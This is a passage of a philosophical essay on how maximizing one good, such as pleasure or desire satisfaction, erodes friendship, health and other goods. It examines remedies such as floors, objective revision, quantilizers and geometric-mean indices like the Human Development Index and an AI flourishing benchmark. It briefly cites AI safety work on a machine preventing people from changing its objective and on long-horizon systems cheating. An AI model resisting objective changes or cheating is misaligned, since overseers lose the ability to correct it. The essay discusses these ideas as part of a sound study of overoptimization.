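Whether hedonium contains any satisfied desires is harder to decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that a life increasingly optimized for pleasure might come to resemble undifferentiated bliss, with fewer and fewer meaningful preferences. But if pleasure is by definition a wanted experience, hedonium always contains at least that one fulfilled desire. A desire theorist who simply adds up fulfilled desires could then rate hedonium almost as highly as a hedonist does, while one who counts only people's plans for their lives would give it no value. In either case, hedonium contains no knowledge or friendship.

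A woman who wants only her own pleasure can't go this far, because she has to continue existing to feel it. Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to a human mind might destroy personal identity. If remaining the same person requires memory, she will keep some memory as a means to future pleasure.

### Satisfying desires by changing them

Suppose a woman wants good health and real friends, and nothing can change what she wants. Anyone trying to satisfy her desires has to give her both, unless something she wants more takes the same resources. Satisfying her desires is less certain to give her pleasure. Parfit repeats the philosopher James Griffin's example of Sigmund Freud, who near the end of his life preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. Freud refused pain-killing drugs, which satisfied his desire but left him feeling much worse.

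Desires are easier to satisfy if they can be changed. Parfit imagines someone offering to improve your life by making you an addict. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for an injection, and you will always have a supply. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, provided you take the injection within the hour, and you spend the rest of each day as you do now. On what Parfit calls a summative theory, which adds up the strengths of fulfilled desires and subtracts those of unfulfilled ones, this makes your life better even though you would rather not be an addict, because that wish is weaker than the desires you fulfil every morning. Parfit finds this conclusion implausible.

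As he describes the case, desire satisfaction rises every day while pleasure, health and friendship stay where they were, so this is pure decoupling. It becomes a trade-off if more injections are available. Suppose each injection takes two minutes and fulfils a new desire of strength 10, while a three-hour evening with friends fulfils a desire of strength 60. An addict who stays at home can have 90 injections, which score 900. Missing her friends subtracts 60, which leaves 840, compared with 60 if she goes out, so if she maximizes the total she will never see her friends.

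Shulman and Bostrom take this further by considering digital minds whose preferences are trivial to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist or that someone press a red button at least once. If preferences are defined by how they help explain behaviour, such a mind could have them without being conscious. The most resource-efficient way to satisfy a vast number of desires might therefore involve no pleasure.

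*The Desire Machine*, a paper on desire theories of well-being, describes the same shortcut for a human being. Minor brain surgery makes a person want everything that actually happens. Unlike Parfit's addict, she also feels pleasure, because everything she sees pleases her. But she has no reason to change anything and sinks into lethargy. Her desires no longer protect anything, because if her friends stop calling or she falls ill, she wants that too.

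Whether the surgery benefits her depends on which desires we use to judge it. If we use the ones she had beforehand, she should refuse, because someone who stops wanting friends will do less to keep them. But by that standard almost any change of desire is a mistake, and children who want to be astronauts should never give up the idea. If we use the desires she has afterwards, it seems better to acquire ones that are easy to fulfil, such as a desire to take up woodworking rather than go to Mars. The best desires to acquire would then be those that are already fulfilled, so this standard would favour using the machine.

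Parfit's remedy is to count only global preferences, which concern a person's whole life or a large part of it. The addict would always prefer not to be one, so the drug makes her life worse. But this works only because the drug doesn't change her global preference. Parfit also counts the preferences she would have in each life open to her, so a treatment that made her passionately glad to be an addict could still count as improving her life.

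*The Desire Machine* considers requiring new desires to fit coherently with old ones, but finds this too weak because someone with no desires at all is perfectly coherent. The paper proposes weighting each fulfilled desire by how fitting it is, meaning how much its object is worth wanting. Contentedly accepting injustice, illness or loneliness would then add little to anyone's welfare. Friendship would again be protected, but only because the theory now treats it as worth wanting. The paper acknowledges that this weighting partly abandons the idea that a person's good depends only on what she happens to want.

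### Achievement without enjoyment

An ordinary scientist needs some rest and enjoyment to keep working, so maximizing only her achievements would still leave her some pleasure as a means to them. Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital "super-achievers" that need neither. They borrow an account by the philosophers Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas, on which the best achievements involve reaching difficult goals through plans with many layers of smaller plans. A super-achiever could pursue ever more elaborate projects without tiring or losing interest, and the account doesn't require it to enjoy them.

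Maximizing achievement can also frustrate desires. Parfit discusses John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass in different lawns, and supposes that the man could make great progress in applied mathematics instead. We could maximize his achievements only by getting him to do mathematics, which would go against his desire to count grass. If he loves counting and hates mathematics, the change would also reduce his pleasure.

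Some philosophers would deny that joyless achievement is worth maximizing. On Parfit's composite view, achievement has no value without pleasure. Kraut (2024) sees no value in virtue that is never active and involves no conscious thoughts, feelings or desires, and he thinks the same objection applies to knowledge, love and accomplishment. He suggests instead that intellectual exploration, feelings of love and a sense of accomplishment make a life go well, because these are experiences. On this view, an unconscious super-achiever's life would not go well, but a miserable one's still could, since exploring ideas can be gruelling. The view also faces the experience machine objection again, because the machine could provide a sense of accomplishment.

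Many objective lists include pleasure, which limits how much of it a maximizer will give up. Suppose someone has 16 hours a day, each hour of work adds one unit to her welfare, and p hours of enjoyment add 4√p units. She does best by working for 12 hours and enjoying herself for four, which gives 12 + 8 = 20 units. She keeps half the pleasure that a whole day of enjoyment would give her, whereas a maximizer of achievement alone would keep none. Without the diminishing returns, being on the list would not be enough to protect pleasure, just as a smaller weight did not protect beauty when the frontier was straight.

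### When one per cent is enough

Whether wealth removes these conflicts depends on how much more of each good extra resources can buy. Some goods level off, so that past a certain point more money may do little for a person's friendships, for example. Others may grow in proportion to resources, as pleasure would if twice as much hedonium could hold twice as much of it.

Suppose that devoting a share s of all resources to friendship produces a fraction 1 − e^(−500s) of the maximum possible friendship, and that the remaining resources produce pleasure in proportion to their amount.

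| Share for friendship | Friendship, as a share of its maximum | Pleasure, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 92% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 99.3% | 99% |
| 2% | 99.995% | 98% |

One per cent of the resources secures over 99 per cent of the friendship. Someone who maximizes only pleasure still spends nothing on friendship, because even that 1 per cent would produce more pleasure if spent on pleasure instead.

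The result is very different if she cares about friendship even slightly. Suppose she values the maximum amount of friendship at w times the maximum amount of pleasure. If w is above 1/500, she does best by giving friendship a share of ln(500w)/500.

| Weight on friendship (w) | Share for friendship | Friendship, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.32% | 80% |
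| 0.1 | 0.78% | 98% |
| 1 | 1.24% | 99.8% |

Even a weight of a hundredth saves four-fifths of the friendship, because the first units are so cheap.

If her resources doubled, she would spend exactly the same amount on friendship, because each extra unit of resources would still produce as much pleasure as before. The friendship would take half as large a share of her resources, but it would be no safer. Someone who had spent nothing on friendship would still spend nothing. More resources would change her choice only if pleasure leveled off too. Extra pleasure would then become worth less and less to her, until even a faint concern for friendship was enough to decide how she spent the rest.

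MacAskill and Moorhouse examine a similar argument about altruism. What people want for themselves usually levels off faster than what they want for the world, so very rich people might spend almost everything on others. They find this only partly convincing, because some people might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a return of 5 per cent. They give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6 per cent of that return. This is weak evidence about people millions of times richer, but it gives little support to the idea that wealth alone makes people generous.

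### Setting aside a galaxy

Protecting a bounded good also takes few resources when different people want different things. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to digital minds that get far more welfare from each unit, and giving 99.99 per cent to the digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. The last policy produces about 99.99 per cent as much total welfare as the best one. Humans might find it over 90 per cent as good as having everything, because total resources would be so much larger than today's wealth.

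Bostrom made a similar proposal in *Superintelligence*. If morality required turning the accessible universe into hedonium, he would be inclined to set aside the Milky Way for humans and animals, which would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. He thought this was consistent with placing great weight on morality.

Olle Häggström disagrees in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). He argues that the other galaxies will be full of hedonium whatever we decide about this one, so they are irrelevant to the choice. The choice is between, say, 10²⁴ beings thriving in the Milky Way and 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. By the hedonist's standard, choosing the smaller number would be worse than every other wrong that people have committed on Earth. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve and objects only to the claim that it is compatible with taking such a morality seriously.

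His objection is sound if value grows in proportion to resources, because a tiny fraction of an enormous total is still a large loss. The preserve makes sense for someone who also values other things or has to bargain with people who do, but a hedonist with complete control would have no reason to leave it alone.

### Bliss and wisdom in the same life

People with two different views can sometimes use the same resources to create something both groups value highly, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a "hybrid good". For example, if hedonists care only about bliss and others care mainly about wisdom, they might agree to create a society whose members have both.

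The gain from pooling resources depends on how many a life with both goods requires. Suppose a blissful life and a wise life each take one unit of resources, while a life that is both takes 1.25. A hedonist and someone who values only wisdom have 50 units each. Separately, they can create 50 blissful lives and 50 wise ones, but together they can create 80 lives that are both, so each gets 30 more lives of the kind they value. If the combined life took two units or more, they would gain nothing by pooling. A hedonist who owned all 100 units would create 100 blissful lives without any wisdom.

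MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that such bargains would achieve much between views on which value grows in proportion to resources. The most efficient design for each view is probably very specific, and a compromise between two designs may serve neither well. Even people who seem to agree could gain little. Two hedonists may disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently, and each will think the other is wasting resources. A good bargain could also go wrong if one side threatened to create things the other finds terrible.

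In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom is more hopeful about combining goods. He imagines a "solved world" in which machines have made human labour obsolete and people can reshape human nature, and asks what would then give life meaning. He thinks that even if such lives lacked some of the meaning that necessary work provides, they could be extremely good in other ways. People could take immense pleasure in beauty and understanding, in activities they pursue for their own sake, in purposes they set for one another and in shared traditions. This is close to Parfit's composite of pleasure and worthwhile things. It requires that the goods fit into one life and that whoever shapes that life cares about more than the pleasure.

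In "No Easy Eutopia", the companion to their essay on compromise, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value. They offer a model in which the value of the future is the product of many factors, each between zero and one. With ten factors at 0.8 each, the product is only about 0.11. If nine factors are 1 and the last is 0.01, the product is 0.01. In this model, as when welfare was a geometric mean, an abundance of pleasure can't make up for a missing good. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing.

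A life can score low in this model without being bleak. Moorhouse notes in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that our own world without its harm and pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, and that it would be a mistake to think of it as barren or hollow. He and Bostrom could therefore agree on every fact about a happy, healthy and sociable future and still disagree about whether it was a triumph or a small part of what was possible.

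The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined the related idea that value is fragile, meaning that slightly different sets of values lead to very different places under extreme optimization. A slightly mistaken account of happiness might match the correct one for every life anyone has lived, but fail for the strange minds a powerful optimizer could build. How much is lost depends on the mistake. Someone who slightly overrates cheerfulness relative to calm might still create good lives, while someone who forgets that happiness has to be conscious could create none.

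Carlsmith thinks the worry is notably stronger when the optimization is extreme. Bostrom's utopians could leave part of their resources unused and still have friends, health and more pleasure than anyone has today. MacAskill and Moorhouse think stopping there could forfeit most of the possible value if value keeps growing with resources. But someone whose account of happiness is slightly wrong does more damage by continuing to optimize.

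## Rules that keep unpursued goods from being driven down

The harm from ignoring a good depends on whether that good decouples from the pursued one or trades off against it. If pleasure and friendship decouple, a woman who thinks only of pleasure keeps her friends but misses the chance to have better friendships. If they trade off, she loses friends and may never get them back. She often can't tell in advance which will happen, so she needs rules that sacrifice little if the goods decouple and limit the damage if they trade off.

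### Floors and frozen goods

The simplest rule sets a floor below which an unpursued good may not fall. The table shows the results of maximizing happiness subject to a floor for beauty in Neth's example. The best feasible total is about 6.64.

| Floor for beauty | Happiness | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 6.00 |

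Producing the first unit of beauty reduces happiness by only 0.08 units. If the two goods had separate budgets, a floor at or below the present level of beauty would not reduce happiness.

But a maximizer will still push beauty down to the floor. Someone who has three units of beauty and sets the floor at one can lose two. A floor of four is too high, because it takes more from happiness than it saves in beauty. A floor for friendship is harder to set than one for income, since nobody knows the threshold for friendship.

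A stricter rule freezes every unpursued good at its present level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in overall value, provided the proxy values the remaining goods correctly. Someone who starts with two units each of happiness and beauty would reach four of happiness and keep two of beauty. But someone who already has four of happiness and two of beauty is on the frontier and can't move, although giving up some happiness for beauty would raise her total.

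Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to avoid affecting "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes". Researchers have tried to address this by limiting how much a machine changes the world overall. A person who applied that rule to her own life would have to turn down a new job or a move to a new city, even if it would not harm her friendships.

### Revising the objective

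A person can replace the maximizer's objective as her circumstances change. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, she reviews the results at regular intervals and chooses which goods to pursue next. This doesn't help if the maximizer is wasteful, since it might destroy a great deal of friendship for a tiny gain in pleasure before the first review. In that case, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the maximizer is efficient.

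One rule is to pursue the most sensitive goods, meaning those that add most to overall value per extra unit of the resource. Small gains in the proxy, which counts only those goods, then raise overall value too. This is no longer guaranteed when the most sensitive good left out is as sensitive as all those included.

Suppose a woman's welfare is the sum of her pleasure, health, friendship and knowledge, and the squares of these four amounts can add up to at most 100. She has 8.54 units of pleasure and three of each other good. If she can pursue only two goods at a time, the rule doesn't determine which two, because the three neglected goods are equally sensitive.

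A second version of the rule solves this problem. She pursues the most and least sensitive goods together, valuing both correctly, and holds the others constant. The table shows the result if she continues with each pair until the two goods are equally sensitive.

| Pair pursued | Pleasure | Health | Friendship | Knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.54 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 17.5 |
| Pleasure and health | 6.40 | 6.40 | 3 | 3 | 18.8 |
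| Pleasure and friendship | 5 | 6.40 | 5 | 3 | 19.4 |
| Health and knowledge | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20.0 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this version always leads to the best feasible point, but their proof assumes that returns never increase. A woman who would enjoy the violin only after years of practice might never take it up, because each extra hour seems worth less than an hour of something else.

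Neth objects that the rule requires measuring every good and its effect on overall value, and that someone who could do this would hardly need a proxy. The objection is weaker for a person planning her own life than for a government, because she only has to judge whether another hour with friends would do her more good than another hour at concerts. She may judge badly when the effects are slow, as they often are with health.

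She must also be able to act on the review. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that a machine must not prevent people from changing its objective. Cravings can prevent a person from changing her own objective, as they did in the patient with the electrode in her thalamus.

### Optimizing less hard

Another approach is to keep the imperfect objective but pursue it less hard. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced a proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor to replace maximizers with "quantilizers". Her example of the danger of maximizing is a machine that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

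A quantilizer starts from a trusted set of options, such as the lives people ordinarily lead. It ranks them by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it would be in a random choice from the whole set, so expected harm can grow by at most the same factor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random choice is very likely safe, whereas optimizing as hard as possible might mean selecting from only the bad apples.

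Suppose a woman can choose among 10,000 ordinary lives, across which pleasure and friendship are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. The most pleasant life is an exception that ends in ruin. If she maximizes pleasure, she will certainly choose it. The averages below exclude the ruinous life and are in standard deviations above the mean.

| Fraction she picks from | Average pleasure | Average friendship | Chance of ruin |
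|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.88 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1 in 100 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.68 | 1 in 10 |

Friendship rises with pleasure because she is selecting among existing lives, not moving hours from friends to pleasure.

*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. If most ordinary lives involve some serious harm that the proxy doesn't measure, such as chronic lack of sleep, choosing among those lives offers little protection. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, states a related assumption, that people may leave some possible failures out of an objective but not the mistakes they themselves often make.

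Caution also reduces the good being pursued. In the table, moving from the top 0.1 per cent to the top 10 per cent halves her pleasure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rejects weaker optimization as a safety measure for AI systems because it would reduce performance too much. The paper is more favourable to short planning horizons, which make a system less likely to work out elaborate ways to cheat. A short horizon would be bad for a person who maximizes pleasure, since she looks after her health mainly for the sake of later pleasure.

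Neth suggests "chill optimization", in which we pursue the best proxy we can construct, stop as soon as things get worse overall, and then look for a better proxy. We need to know only whether overall value is rising or falling. Someone who starts with two units each of happiness and beauty would stop once happiness passed four, because her total peaks at six when happiness is four.

She has to notice quickly, though. If she realizes only after losing a unit of beauty, her total is already down to 5.17, and stopping doesn't bring back what she has lost. Neth points out that the effects of optimization may be delayed, and that something unrelated, such as a natural disaster, may be making things worse.

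### Scores that one low value drags down

A person can also combine every good she cares about into a single score that a low value for any one of them drags down. The geometric mean, which for two goods is the square root of their product, is such a score. It gives a life with 10 units of pleasure and 1 of friendship about 3.2, lower than the 5 it gives a life with 5 units of each, even though the first life has the higher arithmetic mean, 5.5 to 5.

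With a geometric mean, the exchange rate between two goods depends on how much of each there is. When pleasure and friendship are both at 5, one more unit of friendship is worth one unit of pleasure, but when pleasure is at 10 and friendship is at 1, it is worth ten. This protects a good even if it has a small weight. In Neth's example, maximizing a sum in which happiness counts nineteen times as much as beauty reduces beauty to zero, while maximizing a geometric mean with the same weights leaves about 1.4 units of beauty.

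However, the result depends on where the scale starts. If we add 20 points to every score, the lopsided life has 30 and 21 and the balanced one has 25 and 25. The lopsided life now wins even on the geometric mean, by about 25.1 to 25. Adding the same number to every score never changes a ranking by arithmetic mean.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) had to make these choices for its Human Development Index, which switched from the arithmetic to the geometric mean in 2010. UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a 1 per cent fall in the health score now has the same effect as a 1 per cent fall in the education or income score. The life expectancy scale starts at 20 years because a society whose members died before they could have children would die out. The income scale starts at $100 a year and is logarithmic, so each extra dollar counts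 for less as a country gets richer.

Under these rules, the extra income per person that makes up for losing a year of life expectancy is approximately y × ln(y/100)/(L − 20), where y is income per person and L is life expectancy. In a country with an income of $200 and a life expectancy of 60, a year is worth about $3.50, or 1.7 per cent of income. In a country with an income of $50,000 and a life expectancy of 80, it is worth about $5,200, or 10 per cent. With an arithmetic mean, a year would be worth the same share of income in both countries.

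Martin Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated that in the 2010 index a year of life was worth $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe could therefore have raised its score with a policy that added 52 cents to each person's yearly income but cut life expectancy by a year. The geometric mean gives the most protection to the lowest score, which in Zimbabwe was income.

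In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion agreed that it was a mistake for the old formula to let one good fully make up for another, but he preferred a different index with more reasonable exchange rates between goods. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that this type of index has more sensible exchange rates, but that the official index ranks countries more sensibly.

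Francisco Rodríguez, who led research at the UN office responsible for the index, replied on the NYU DRI blog that the index measures people's capabilities, not the value of their lives. He reads the figures as showing only that extra income expands capabilities far more in a poor country than in a rich one. He may be right about the index, but a government trying to maximize its score would still act on those exchange rates.

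### A benchmark for AI models

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a geometric mean to score AI models. Its benchmark has 1,229 questions on seven dimensions of a good life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some questions have correct answers, and other AI models judge the responses to the rest. The researchers chose the geometric mean so that a model couldn't make up for weakness in one dimension with strength in another.

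Of the 28 models tested, OpenAI's o3 came first with 72 out of 100, although it scored only 43 on faith. The arithmetic mean of its seven scores is about 73, so using the geometric mean instead lowered its result by less than two points. The penalty becomes severe only when a score is close to zero. If o3 had scored 10 on faith, its geometric mean would have been about 58 and its arithmetic mean about 69.

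The choice of dimensions mattered more. Most of them come from a Harvard research programme whose director regards religious community as a path to flourishing rather than one of its main components. Hilliard and colleagues added faith partly because research links it to flourishing in other areas of life. Without faith, o3's score would rise from 72 to about 78.

People who agree on the list can also disagree about how to score it. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026), from the company behind the benchmark, compares 36 models on the benchmark's general and Christian versions. Anthropic's models scored significantly lower on the Christian version, while the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 models dropped the least. The benchmark rates what models write, so a high score doesn't show that the people who use them have better lives.

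### Goods that nobody has named

A floor or a combined score protects a good only if someone has named that good and can measure it. Suppose the squares of a woman's pleasure, health and friendship can add up to at most 100, and she maximizes the geometric mean of pleasure and health. She ends up with about 7.1 units of each and no friendship, because the formula balances pleasure and health but omits friendship. Listing more goods helps, but Neth points out that even a set of proxies can miss something that nobody can measure. UNDP likewise says that human development is much broader than its Human Development Index.

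Quantilizers can partly protect goods that nobody has named, because ordinary lives contain them. A woman who picks her life at random from the most pleasant 1 per cent of ordinary lives will probably have good friends, even if she never named friendship as a good.
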